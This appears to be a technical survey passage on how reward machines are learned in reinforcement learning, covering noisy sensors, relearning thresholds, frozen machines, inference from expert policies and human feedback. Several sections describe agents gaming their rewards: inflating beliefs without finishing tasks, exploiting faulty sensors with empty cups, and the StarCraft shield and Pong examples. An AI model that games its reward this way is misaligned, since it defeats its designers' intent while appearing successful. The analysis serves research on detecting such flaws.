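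To infer an automaton, Prob-IRM samples ten definite traces from each uncertain one, including each event at random according to its estimated probability. Identical traces form a single example whose weight grows with their number. ILASP looks for the automaton that minimizes the sum of its length and the weights of the examples it gets wrong. ILASP can therefore leave a rare trace unexplained if explaining it would take too many extra transitions.

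Prob-IRM cannot add states one at a time the way ISA does, because the search would stop too early. A very small automaton is always a valid solution if it ignores enough examples. Prob-IRM instead allows up to ten states from the beginning.

The relearning criterion also uses beliefs. After each episode, Prob-IRM computes

error(v, ṽ) = −Σᵢ vᵢ log ṽᵢ.

Here v has a 1 for the actual outcome (goal, dead end or unfinished) and 0 otherwise. The vector ṽ holds the belief in the accepting state, the belief in the rejecting state and the remainder. The error is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability the automaton assigned to the actual outcome, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Prob-IRM infers a new automaton when the average error since the last relearning exceeds a threshold β of 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55. It also waits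 for a minimum number of episodes between attempts, and it adopts the new automaton only if ILASP scores it better than the old one.

The beliefs also determine the training rewards. The reward for each step is the increase in the agent's belief that it has reached the accepting state, minus the increase in its belief that it has reached the rejecting state. An agent could therefore earn reward by changing its belief without finishing the task. Parac and colleagues point out that the update treats repeated readings in one cell as independent evidence. An agent that stays on the coffee cell for three such readings raises its belief from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96 without learning anything new. Doubtful office readings could inflate the belief in the accepting state in the same way.

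Relearning limits this kind of exploitation. Prob-IRM ends an episode when the total belief in the accepting and rejecting states reaches 0.5. If the task is unfinished, the error is at least 0.69, so an agent that does this in every episode pushes the average error above 0.6, which triggers relearning. But an agent that raises its belief in acceptance only to 0.4 earns a reward of 0.4 with an error of 0.51, and it can do so in every episode without triggering relearning. Parac and colleagues report that the repeated readings had little effect in their experiments, perhaps because finishing the task earned more.

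### How Prob-IRM compares

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks and on three tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball into other balls of given colours. They set the probability that a detected event was real to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy (or the sensors for both coffee and mail when the agent had to fetch both).

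These noise levels are lower than they may seem. For an event that occurs in one of 108 cells, a detection has an 80% chance of being correct only if the sensor errs about once in 430 readings.

The comparison included a correct handcrafted automaton with the same belief tracking, recurrent PPO (which has a neural memory instead of an automaton), and ISA.

| Task | Prob-IRM against the handcrafted automaton | Recurrent PPO | ISA with noisy sensors |
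| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee to the office | equal in the end, but slower | not solved reliably | much worse than without noise |
| Coffee and mail to the office | comparable | not solved | worse still |
| Four places in order | comparable at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | not solved | did not converge |
| Red, green, blue in order | close | much slower | much worse than without noise |
| Red before green, blue at any time | equal, and as fast | slower, but solved | worse than without noise |
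| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | solved at all levels | no progress | failed even without noise |

The experiment collected many counterexamples before each relearning, and on the last task ISA timed out on the resulting batch. This failure probably has little to do with noise.

When all the relevant sensors were noisy in the coffee task, Prob-IRM did better than the correct, handcrafted automaton. With the handcrafted automaton, small probabilities of false detections accumulated during an episode until the belief in the accepting state ended it prematurely. The learned automaton accumulated this belief more slowly. At a reliability of 0.8, Prob-IRM did well on tasks with sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and did far worse at five.

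The threshold β made little difference when Parac and colleagues varied it from 0 to 2 in the task with both coffee and mail. They attribute this to the check on ILASP's score, which blocks unhelpful replacements. However, this task gives no reward until the agent has delivered both items, so an agent with a wrong automaton can't settle for a smaller reward. The ablation therefore does not test whether a high threshold would let an agent keep a mediocre policy.

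Weighted examples also allow Prob-IRM to return to an automaton that the agent has refuted, which JIRP and ISA never do. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent may visit either A or B. The examples have a total weight of 10, and an extra transition adds a penalty of 6. Whenever the A traces and B traces each have a weight below 6, ignoring one kind gives a lower total penalty than representing both. ILASP first learns an automaton for A, then one for B as the B traces accumulate, then the one for A again.

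The cycle slows because each switch takes more new traces than the last, about 500 million by the hundredth. Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely in practice, partly because the traces of a trained policy vary little.

### When the map of events is wrong

Some detection errors are tied to a location and recur whenever the agent returns there. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022), the agent has a probability for each event at each location. It treats an event as present if its probability is at least 0.5 and updates the probabilities as new readings arrive.

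If the agent's map is wrong, there may be no reward machine that fits the labels and rewards it records. In one example, the agent must bring coffee to an office while avoiding obstacles, and its map shows a nonexistent office next to the real one. An agent that carries coffee through the false office to the real one records "office" twice and earns a reward of 1 at the second. If it can instead wait in the false office, it records the same labels and earns nothing. Because the same labels lead to different rewards, inferring another automaton from them cannot resolve the contradiction, and the map must be corrected.

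Verginis and colleagues therefore adapt JIRP to learn both. According to Parac and colleagues, the algorithm keeps two maps, one for labelling the traces used in inference and one with the best estimate so far, and restarts learning when they differ significantly. This lets it relabel old traces. Verginis and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a correct machine and a successful policy if the estimated events eventually match the real ones with probability above 0.5 and the episodes are long enough. Their map depends on tracking repeated visits to the same place, which is difficult in continuous environments like WaterWorld.

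### A 3% error and a 5% threshold

A trigger that averages over episodes can miss a real error in the automaton. Suppose the learner infers a new automaton only when more than 5% of the episodes since the last relearning contradict the current one, a threshold meant to allow for sensor errors. If the sensors work perfectly but the automaton has an error that shows up in 3% of episodes, the agent sees about 30 counterexamples over 1,000 episodes and the learner does not relearn. JIRP would have inferred a new automaton after the first counterexample.

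If the error is an over-prediction that the agent can pursue at will, the share of episodes that contradict the automaton rises as the agent learns to pursue it, and eventually passes 5%. This can take a long time because the average includes all the earlier episodes. After 10,000 episodes at 3%, it takes another 211 episodes if every one contradicts the automaton, about 1,330 if one in five does, and 20,000 if only 6% do. A moving average over recent episodes would react sooner, but with a window of 200 episodes, chance alone would push a steady 3% above the threshold in about one window in 25.

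The agent sometimes has only limited opportunities to pursue an over-prediction. If the automaton wrongly rewards entering a storeroom whose door is open in 3% of episodes, the agent may go in every time it can and still stay below the threshold. The loss is small if the agent only misses a delivery in those episodes, but it may be very large if entering the storeroom causes damage.

When the automaton under-predicts reward, the agent learns to avoid the behaviour that would reveal the error. Suppose the automaton ignores mail, and the agent delivers mail without coffee in 3% of its early episodes. As the agent settles on coffee and explores less, that share falls towards zero. The learner then keeps an automaton that reduces the agent's return by a third, even though it has already seen many counterexamples.

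Prob-IRM relearns when the average error exceeds a threshold, so its tolerance for contradictory episodes also depends on how confident the automaton is. Suppose the automaton gives the actual outcome a probability of 1% in contradictory episodes and 99% in all others. Each contradictory episode then has an error of 4.6. If 3% of episodes are contradictory, the average error is 0.15, far below the threshold of 0.6. About 13% of episodes must be contradictory to trigger relearning. If the automaton gives the actual outcome a probability of exactly zero, the error is infinite and one episode is enough, as in ISA.

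Grouping the episodes by their labels would help, because sensor errors are usually spread over many label sequences, whereas a mistake in the automaton affects the same ones repeatedly. In the mail example, contradictions occur in 3% of all episodes but in every episode with mail and no coffee.

Prob-IRM already uses such counts to infer an automaton, but not to decide whether to infer one. Its examples have a total weight of 3,200, so each of the three outcomes gets about 1,070 if all of them occur. A trace that makes up 3% of the successes then has a weight of about 32. A transition adds a penalty of only 2, plus 1 for each condition on it, so ILASP would probably include the mail route if the threshold ever allowed it to run. Much rarer traces would be left out, because Prob-IRM discards examples with a weight below 2, a cutoff equivalent to about one in 500 traces of a given outcome.

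### Events that no label records

Averaging cannot remove a contradiction caused by a missing label. Suppose that rewards are exact again and delivering mail still earns a reward, but the labels record only coffee and the office. A mail delivery then produces five empty labels, o and a reward of 1, while a direct walk produces three empty labels, o and a reward of 0. JIRP can fit both with a three-state machine that counts empty labels and rewards an agent for arriving on its sixth step. An agent that arrives empty-handed on its sixth step refutes this machine, and after that no deterministic machine fits the sample.

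Treating the difference as noise makes the problem worse. To cover rewards of both 0 and 1 after the same labels, a designer would have to set ε_c to 0.5 in SRMI. A machine with one state and a mean of 0.5 for every office visit then fits every trace. Under this machine, the direct walk is the best policy because it is the quickest way to the office. The agent takes it and earns 0, which is within 0.5 of the prediction, so it can repeat the walk in every episode without finding a counterexample, although the mail route would give a return of 0.59. The version of SRMI that keeps averages doesn't fix this, because it also updates the machine only after a counterexample.

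The designer can sometimes avoid missing labels by recording more. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* suggests using the transition itself as the label when nobody knows which events matter, as in Harvest. Picking up the mail then has its own label because it happens in a particular cell. However, a 5 × 5 grid with four moves has up to 100 such labels instead of two or three events, so there are far more automaton entries to learn and the agent sees each sequence less often. This approach also fails if the agent's position does not reveal the event, for example if the mail tray is sometimes empty and the agent can't tell.

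Replaying a trajectory can help distinguish a missing label from noise. If the rewards are noisy, repeating exactly the same moves produces different rewards. If the labels omit an event that depends only on where the agent has been, the same moves always earn the same reward, and conflicting rewards appear only between different trajectories with the same labels. The test requires an environment where the agent can repeat its moves exactly, and the need for repeated trajectories stopped the baseline in Harvest.

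## Learning with no true reward to compare against

Noisy rewards and missing labels weaken the comparison between prediction and observation, but the comparison becomes impossible when the agent receives its rewards from the reward machine. The rewards ρ are then H(λ) by construction, so the test H(λ) ≠ ρ compares H(λ) with itself. The exposure probability is zero under every policy, and more exploration or longer episodes cannot raise it. This holds whether the agent plans with the machine, learns from its predictions, uses it as memory or receives shaping rewards from it.

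If rewards come from the environment, a planner using the one-state machine that rewards every office visit refutes it on the first direct walk to the office. If rewards come from the machine, the agent receives the predicted 1 at the end of the walk and can keep entering the office empty-handed forever. The preprint pseudocode of Rens and colleagues illustrates how a designer can build such a loop by accident. An expert value could still show that H predicts too little, but the random search for a counterexample would then never end.

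### How the true reward goes missing

In some projects, nobody measures the reward at any stage. The designer has only an expert's behaviour and infers a machine that would explain it. In others, the designer learns the machine from true rewards, freezes it and then trains a policy on its outputs, perhaps because true rewards are expensive to collect. A delivery robot may also learn its machine and policy together in a laboratory, where a person confirms each delivery, and then work in offices without that confirmation.

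The laboratory-trained robot is in the best position because its final policy has already tested the learned machine against true rewards. If the offices resemble the laboratory, the robot will meet wrong predictions about as rarely as it did at the end of training. In a new building, it may meet them more often. In the grid of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues where every route to the office passes the coffee machine, the learned machine requires only that the agent enter the office. A robot trained there would arrive without coffee in any building with a direct route, and it would never discover the mistake because it would receive no rewards.

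A frozen machine is riskier because the policy goes on changing after the last check.

### Checking a machine before freezing it

Angluin described a practical substitute for the equivalence query. The learner draws random traces, compares the hypothesis with the truth on each one, and accepts the hypothesis if they all agree. To test its i-th hypothesis, it draws

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

traces, rounded up. Here ε is the error rate that the designer will tolerate (not the exploration rate), and δ is the acceptable chance of ever accepting a worse machine. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis needs 369 traces, the second 439 and the third 508.

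A machine that errs on more than a fraction ε of the traces passes n independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). With n set by the formula above, this is at most δ/2ⁱ for the i-th hypothesis. These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many hypotheses the learner tests.

So if 369 traces all agree with the first hypothesis, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that it is wrong on at most 1% of traces. This claim holds only for the distribution the traces were drawn from. Suppose the test traces in the coffee-or-mail world are random walks of six steps. Only 9 of the 4⁶ = 4,096 walks deliver mail, so a machine that ignores mail is wrong on 0.22% of them. This machine passes the test 44% of the time, and the claim about it is true. Yet an agent that plans with it takes the coffee route in every episode and loses a third of its return.

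An over-prediction can do more damage. The machine in the earlier example has only one error, which is that it rewards picking up mail when the agent is already carrying something. It agrees with every test trace from an expert who always fetches mail once and delivers it, whether there are 369 traces or a million. But a planner using this machine steps on and off the mail cell forever, so it runs into the error in every episode and earns no true reward.

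Part of the problem is the timing of the check. Optimising a policy means searching for traces with a high predicted return, so the search tends to find traces whose return the learned automaton over-predicts. A check made before the search can easily miss these errors. If the designer instead trains the policy first and then checks a single episode against the true reward, the mail error appears immediately. This requires the designer to keep the true reward available until the policy has stopped changing.

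Another kind of check does not depend on any policy. Rens and colleagues note that if the designer knows an upper limit on the number of states in the true machine, a finite set of test sequences is enough to establish whether the hypothesis is correct, though their own agent explores at random instead. If two machines with k and n states differ, they must differ on some sequence of at most k + n − 1 labels. If we again ignore empty labels, two-state machines in the coffee-or-mail world that differ must do so within three labels, so 27 sequences are enough. For four-state machines over eight labels, testing every sequence of seven labels would take about 2 million tests. Better test suites need fewer tests, but the agent must still be able to produce each sequence, and the result is reliable only if the true machine has no more states than assumed.

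### Inferring a machine from an expert's choices

If nobody measures the reward, an expert's behaviour can serve as evidence instead. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy that is optimal for it. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) extends this to reward machines. The observer sees where the expert is and which labels occur, but not the rewards or the state of the expert's reward machine.

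The expert maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, which is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step. The unique best policy for this objective takes every action with positive probability and prefers actions with higher values. An observer who watches long enough therefore sees every attainable label sequence, including those a greedy expert would avoid. In the coffee-or-mail world, a greedy expert would always fetch the mail, so its behaviour would contain no evidence about coffee.

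What the observer can learn is the prefix-tree policy, which gives the expert's action probabilities for each position s and each label sequence σ that can lead there:

π(a | s, σ) = π_prod(a | s, δ\*(u₀, σ)).

Here π_prod is the policy the expert follows, which depends on the expert's position and machine state, and δ\*(u₀, σ) is the state the machine reaches from its start state u₀ after reading σ.

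If the expert acts differently in the same position after two different label sequences, the two sequences must leave the machine in different states. In the cell just west of the office, for example, an expert with mail usually steps east, while an empty-handed expert usually turns back. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of sequences a negative example. It rules out every one-state machine, even though the observer has seen no reward.

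The algorithm gives all the negative examples, which are pairs of histories, to a SAT solver and looks for the smallest machine that separates each pair, starting from one state. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method then finds rewards for the machine's transitions that make the expert's policy optimal. A contradiction here is a pair of histories that the candidate machine maps to the same state but the expert treats differently.

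Some differences between machines do not affect the policy. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix-tree policy, and an observer of this kind cannot tell them apart. For example, the expert behaves identically whether or not the true machine's outputs include the shaping rewards described earlier, so the observer may recover either version.

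Such ambiguity is harmless when the agent has the expert's objective and works in the expert's environment, because every machine in the class then leads to the expert's policy. But the expert's choices provide no evidence about label sequences that cannot occur in its environment, so the machine's predictions for them are arbitrary. In a building where those sequences can occur, the agent may act on these predictions, and it has no reward signal to correct them.

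If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u states, it is enough for the observer to know the prefix-tree policy for sequences of up to |S|·u² labels. The proof removes loops from longer sequences, as in the proof of the shorter bound on episode length for JIRP.

Much shorter sequences were enough in the experiments. The table compares the lengths Shehab and colleagues used with the lengths the theorem gives when u is the size of the true machine.

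| Task | Environment states | Length given by the theorem | Length used | Machines that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 256 | 6 | 6, identical except for the names of the states |
| The same, with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | identical except for names |
| Stack three blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | 2, identical except for names |
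| Stack them in two arrangements and avoid another | 60 | 960 | 8 | more than 1,000 |

Adding the hallway to the environment raises the minimum number of labels needed to reach the last state of the patrol machine from three to five, because the agent now passes through the hallway between rooms. Even such small tasks produce many negative examples, with 168,341 for the first patrol. If the designer knows that staying in a room has no further effect, the algorithm can discard repetitions, which leaves 7,264.

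In the last task, an observer cannot tell success from permanent failure by watching the expert's choices. A robot that completes both arrangements earns 1 at every step from then on, while one that passes through the forbidden arrangement earns 0.2 and then nothing more. In both final situations no action makes any difference, so the expert acts uniformly at random. When Shehab and colleagues allowed only three states instead of four, they found a single smaller machine, apart from renaming, which presumably merges the two situations. This may not hurt the robot's performance, because the rewards on the transitions into the merged state can still differ. But a person who monitors the robot through the machine's state could not tell whether it had succeeded or failed.

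These results assume the observer knows the exact action probabilities. With finitely many demonstrations, the estimated probabilities for two histories will differ by chance even if the machine is in the same state after both. Treating every such difference as a negative example would add states that the true machine lacks. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, extends the theory to demonstrations and adds tests on a robotic arm and on data from mouse experiments.

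### Choosing which histories to ask about

So far, the observer has known which labels matter. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this assumption too. Its learner sees only the sequence of cells the expert visits and the expert's action probabilities after each sequence. It must infer both which cells share a label and how the labels change the machine's state. The same length, |S|·u², is still enough.

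The number of possible cell sequences grows exponentially with their length, so using all of them quickly becomes impractical. Shehab and colleagues therefore let the learner choose what to ask:

1. It infers many machines that fit the expert's behaviour on short sequences.
2. It looks for pairs of longer sequences that end in the same cell and divide these machines evenly, so that about half of them are in one state after both sequences and the rest are in two different states.
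3. It asks how the expert would act after each sequence of the best pairs.
4. If the expert would act differently, the learner discards all the machines that merge the pair. It then moves on to sequences one step longer.

An answer can halve the number of candidate machines only if the expert acts differently after the two sequences. If it acts the same way after both, the learner can't rule out any machines, because two different states may have the same policy.

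The test used a 4 × 4 grid where the agent sometimes slips. In a warehouse task, the expert repeatedly visited a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 machines fitted the expert's behaviour on sequences of three cells, and the learner kept 10,000 of them. When it compared 100 machines at a time, it found the correct one in all 15 trials by sequence length 12. A learner that queried random pairs had made no useful progress by length 20.

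In the patrol task, the learner started with 1,152 machines at length 6 and could ask about up to 250 pairs at each further length. Comparing 200 machines at a time, it reached the correct machine by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials, using at most 1,750 pairs. With random questions, an average of 378 machines remained. An exhaustive version also found the correct machine, using sequences of up to nine cells, but it had to store 414 million negative examples, which took up 24.76 GB. The active version stored 0.147 GB and took about half the time.

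The advantage over random questions is clear, but the expert in these tests is a computed policy that can report its exact probabilities after any history. A human expert could not do this, and Shehab and colleagues describe their framework as a foundation, not yet a practical system. The learner also chooses questions based on where the machines disagree, not on what a trained agent would do, so it can find errors that the agent's own policy would never expose.

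### A method that still needs a reward

In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, Abate, Almulla and colleagues call their method unsupervised, but it relies on a reward. At every step the agent observes its position, the labels and a binary signal that is 1 when it completes the task, and only the state of the automaton is hidden.

The method treats the agent's position and the automaton state together as the state of a hidden Markov model, a random process that an observer sees only in part. The agent first explores at random, and the learner estimates how actions change its position. The Baum-Welch algorithm, a standard method for such models, then estimates which transition probabilities between combined states make the observations most likely. All steps with the same label from the same combined state must lead to the same automaton state, so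 the learner extracts the automaton by merging states until this holds.

The task must be easy enough to complete by random exploration. Abate and colleagues recommend episodes long enough for the agent to complete the task 20–50% of the time. They tested grids of up to 5 × 5 cells and automata of up to five states. A competing SAT-based method had not found the five-state automaton for a 3 × 3 grid after 150,000 seconds. The learner builds the automaton before another method trains the policy on it, so the automaton is frozen in the sense above and the policy never tests it.

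They also prove that data from one environment may not be enough to identify the automaton. In one of their grids, the agent can reach a rewarded cell only through another labelled cell, so an automaton that requires both labels and one that requires only the last label make the same predictions. Their Corollary 1 states that nobody can in general verify that a learned automaton is the true one, even with full knowledge of the environment and of its product with the automaton. As a remedy, they remove every label that the automaton does not need to classify all the observed sequences correctly. This favours the simpler task, which may not be the intended one.

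Abate and colleagues also suggest that a person can read the automaton and confirm that it describes the right task. This does not conflict with their corollary, because the reader knows the intended task, which is information the data do not contain. The reader can notice errors on sequences that no agent has ever produced. It is unclear how well this works for an automaton with dozens of states.

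### Events that reveal the hidden state

Any observation that is possible in one automaton state and impossible in another can refute a wrong automaton, so the contradiction doesn't have to come from a reward. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) build a learner called TCIRL on this idea in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. Its automaton predicts how the environment behaves rather than what rewards it gives.

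In their setting, the environment starts in Phase 1 and switches permanently to Phase 2 once the agent produces a certain pattern of labels. The agent observes a reward but not the pattern or the phase. The reward depends only on the current step and does not identify the phase, so an automaton could predict every reward correctly and still be useless for tracking the switch.

One of their two tasks is a model of genetic therapy on a 5 × 5 grid with four gene sites. In Phase 1, a patient's symptoms rise by one level with probability 0.75 at each step. After the agent visits sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, the symptoms fall by one level with the same probability. A medicine lowers them by five levels, but a second dose given too soon ends the episode. The reward is higher when the symptoms are milder, whatever made them milder.

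TCIRL relies on two events, called markers, that its designer must supply. The rejection marker, here a rise in symptoms, can occur only in Phase 1. The acceptance marker, here a fall in symptoms that the medicine does not explain, can occur only in Phase 2. If the automaton is in a Phase 2 state when symptoms rise, or in a Phase 1 state when they fall without medicine, the episode is a counterexample. A SAT solver then finds the smallest automaton that agrees with the markers in all the stored episodes, much as in JIRP.

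Markers provide less information than the rewards in JIRP because many steps have no marker. Suppose the symptoms rise at step 10 and first fall without medicine at step 14. The switch happened somewhere in between, and the learner needs other episodes to find out which label caused the switch.

Assumption 2 of Corazza and colleagues states what the markers must satisfy:

- Soundness: a marker never occurs in the wrong phase.
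- Completeness: if the pattern has not yet occurred after a label sequence u, a rejection marker is possible after u or after some continuation of u. If the pattern has occurred, an acceptance marker is possible after u or after some beginning of u.

The second condition treats the two markers differently because the solver considers only automata that stay in Phase 2 once they enter it. An automaton that wrongly places u in Phase 2 therefore also places every continuation of u there, and a rejection marker after any of those continuations exposes the error. An automaton that wrongly places u in Phase 1 also places every prefix of u there, and an acceptance marker after any of those prefixes exposes the error.

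The proof that TCIRL finds a correct automaton follows the one for JIRP. Soundness means the true automaton fits every sample, so the learner must eventually settle on a final hypothesis. If that hypothesis were wrong for some attainable sequence in an unfinished episode, completeness would guarantee an attainable counterexample, and constant exploration would eventually find it.

The counterexample never needs to be longer than |S|·n² steps, where n is the number of states of the true automaton. This has the same form as the shorter bound for JIRP. In the therapy task, |S| is 2,500 (the combinations of position, symptoms and side effects) and the automaton has five states, so the bound is about 62,500 steps, while the episodes in the experiment had at most 100.

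TCIRL nevertheless recovered the exact automaton in all 50 training runs, after an average of 2.2 new hypotheses, and no run changed its automaton after 80,000 steps. Its final return was 83.6 out of a possible 100, almost the same as for an agent that had the automaton from the start. A neural network that took the last four steps as input reached 38.1, and q-learning without an automaton reached 32.0. Many of the q-learning agents kept giving the medicine and never reliably triggered the recovery.

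The other task reverses the effect of the switch. The agent controls a red light that moves along a road with three intersections, and can either hold the light or advance it. Three hold-and-advance pairs in a row attract outside traffic to the road and cause lasting congestion. TCIRL again matched the agent that knew the automaton, and in the end it caused the switch in 2.8% of test episodes, compared with 41.3% for the neural network with four steps of memory. Its automata differed from the true one only on sequences with two advances in a row, which end the episode.

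During training, however, every TCIRL agent first learned a policy that caused the congestion in most episodes and only later learned to avoid it. Markers show what has already happened, so they do not protect an agent from a harmful event that it must cause to learn about.

Markers are also frequent in the therapy task. Unless the symptoms are already at their highest or lowest level, a step without medicine shows a marker with probability 0.75, so the chance of seeing none in five such steps is about one in 1,000. Markers may be rarer in other tasks. Suppose recipients in the coffee-or-mail world sometimes send a message, which is a thank-you only after a real delivery and a complaint only after an empty-handed visit. If a wrong prediction produces one of these messages with probability μ, the chance of a contradiction in an episode falls from p to pμ.

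With μ = 0.1, an agent whose machine rewards every office visit walks directly to the office ten times on average before a complaint refutes the machine. An agent following the better of the two coffee policies delivers mail by accident about once in 27,000 episodes, so it would wait about 270,000 episodes for the message that reveals its mistake. If recipients complain but never send thanks, the learner can correct only over-predictions of reward.

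A single false marker can prevent the learner from ever finding a solution. Suppose a measurement error shows a rise in symptoms after an unexplained fall has already established Phase 2. The automaton would then have to leave Phase 2, which the solver does not allow however many states the automaton has, so the solver would keep adding states indefinitely.

### Asking a person

A person who knows the task can also supply the missing comparison. The simplest way is to show the person some of the agent's episodes and ask which rewards it should have received. These answers replace ρ, and the rest of the loop stays the same. If the person checks a randomly chosen fraction f of the episodes, the first counterexample takes 1/(fp) episodes on average. If the agent pursues an over-prediction in every episode, checking 1% of episodes would expose it after about 100 episodes. The same check would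 rarely expose an under-prediction, because the agent rarely produces the episodes that would reveal it.

A human can answer L\*'s membership queries, judging a sequence such as "mail, then office" without anyone carrying it out. This is a considerable advantage over learning from the environment for a task like the emergency shutdown of a power plant. Equivalence queries are harder for a person to answer. Few people could look at an automaton and name a sequence on which it fails, so in practice the learner has to choose sequences for the person to check.

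Choosing questions by disagreement, as Shehab and colleagues do with their expert, works well in the coffee-or-mail world. After one coffee run and one direct walk, 256 two-state machines fit the sample. One answer about mail followed by the office reduces the 256 to 64 and removes the coffee trap before the agent can fall into it.

This approach cannot find an error that all the remaining machines share. In the earlier example, mail earns a reward only if the agent stamps it first. The person truthfully answers that mail followed by the office earns nothing, and neither does a stamp followed by the office. Every two-state machine that fits these answers and the earlier traces predicts no reward for the full sequence of mail, stamp, office. The correct machine needs a third state, so it is not among the candidates. Because the candidates all agree on the full sequence, the learner does not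 ask about it.

People often find it easier to say which of two episodes is better than to assign rewards. Such a preference contradicts a machine that ranks the episodes the other way round. For example, the machine that rewards every office visit ranks the direct walk above the mail delivery, but a person would prefer the delivery.

However, preferences can expose an error only when the compared episodes differ. Once the agent has settled on the direct walk, all its episodes look alike, so the machine assigns them equal returns and the person has no preference between them. Comparing these episodes does not expose the error, although asking the person to label one of them would. A learner that relies on preferences must therefore keep some different behaviour for comparison, such as demonstrations or episodes from earlier policies.

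### Neural reward models

Neural networks that predict reward have the same weakness when their training stops before the policy's does. Christiano and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained a network on comparisons between short clips of an agent's behaviour and used its output as the agent's reward. Normally they kept collecting comparisons as the agent learned. When they instead collected them all at the start, the agent sometimes learned in the video game *Pong* to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The network had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent optimised that part.

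Fresh comparisons serve the same purpose as counterexamples because they test the predictor on the current policy's behavior, but they correct it less reliably. A learner like JIRP must fit every stored trace exactly, so it never proposes a refuted machine again. A network fits its comparisons only on average, and later training may undo an earlier correction. The looser fit also limits the effect of mistakes, since one mistaken comparison shifts the network slightly, whereas every later machine must fit a mistaken reward exactly.

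## When the observed reward is itself wrong

A mistaken reward has a lasting effect on a learner like JIRP because the loop treats every observed reward as correct. The machine A is called "true" only because it produces the rewards the agent observes. The designer may have intended a different machine, W.

An agent can therefore go wrong because the hypothesis H differs from A, or because A differs from W, meaning the environment rewards something the designer did not want. The loop removes the first difference but cannot detect the second, because it compares H(λ) only with the observed rewards ρ.

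JIRP's convergence theorem implies that, in the limit, H(λ) = A(λ) for every attainable label sequence λ. If A and W give different rewards for an attainable sequence, H therefore ends up differing from W at the same steps and by the same amounts. The final policy is optimal for A, but the theorem implies nothing about its value under W.

### An empty cup at the office

Suppose the coffee-or-mail world has a rack of empty cups one cell east of the start. An agent that enters this cell picks up a cup, which produces the label e. The designer wants coffee or mail delivered to the office, but the office sensor responds to any cup, full or empty, and gives a reward of 1.

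The designer gives JIRP the correct machine W as its first hypothesis. The agent learns to fetch mail, which gives a return of 0.59. If its route turns north at the midpoint, the agent already has an empty cup when it turns, and two random steps east take it to the office without mail. This happens in roughly one episode in 1,600. The labels are e, ∅, ∅, o and the observed rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, but W predicts 0, 0, 0, 0.

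JIRP stores this trace and discards W. The trace is the whole sample, so the smallest machine that fits it has one state and rewards every office visit. The designer's knowledge about coffee and mail is also lost, because only the discarded hypothesis contained it. The best policy for the new machine is the direct walk, which passes the rack and earns the predicted 1. The agent discovers that an empty-handed visit earns 0 only if it happens to walk around the rack. The learner then needs two states, and if empty labels don't change the state, e must lead from v0 to v1.

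With further traces, the machine again covers coffee and mail, but the policy stays the same. The agent picks up an empty cup on its first step and enters the office on its fourth. The observed return is 0.73, but the designer gets nothing of value. Every prediction is now correct, so more exploration will not change the result.

A faulty sensor can also make the observed reward too low. If it never registers mail, the agent observes 0 for a mail delivery when W predicts 1. JIRP then adopts a machine that ignores mail, and the agent fetches coffee. One accidental mail delivery was enough to correct the machine in the earlier coffee trap, but here every such delivery confirms the error because the agent observes 0 again.

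Flaws like these occur in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers. In one, the designers of a benchmark based on the game *StarCraft II*, where each agent controls one unit of an army, rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units can regenerate their shields, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of destroying the units. A reward machine that predicted a reward for every round of damage would have been correct, though this experiment did not use one.

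### Advice that the learner discards

A designer who knows something about the task can try to build that knowledge into the learner. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) does this with AdvisoRL, an extension of JIRP. The user supplies one or more advice automata, each of which accepts some label sequences and rejects the rest. A sequence may end in a positive reward only if the automaton accepts it. In the office, a suitable advice automaton accepts every sequence that contains coffee or mail.

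AdvisoRL adds this requirement to the SAT formula. For each advice automaton, extra variables record which of its states can occur together with each state of the reward machine. If a label would take the advice automaton to a rejecting state, the reward machine cannot output a positive reward for that label in the paired state. The solver then looks for the smallest reward machine that fits both the sample and the advice.

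The advice may be wrong, so AdvisoRL checks it against every counterexample. If a trace earns a positive reward that an advice automaton rules out, the algorithm removes the whole automaton and infers a new machine. Neider and colleagues reason that the agent really experienced the trace, "showing that the advice was incorrect".

The main test was an office task in which the agent had to visit b, d, b and g in that order. Each piece of advice named places the agent must visit, in order, before receiving any positive reward. The table gives medians over 30 runs, except for the number of inferences, which is an average.

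| Advice | Training steps until optimal | Total inference time | Machines inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 454,500 | 149.0 s | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 s | 5.0 |
| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 s | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 s | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 s | 2.0 |

Complete advice reduced the training steps by about two thirds and the inference time by more than 99%. Advice that named only the last place, g, also reduced the training steps but increased the inference time, probably because the agent added many more traces to the sample.

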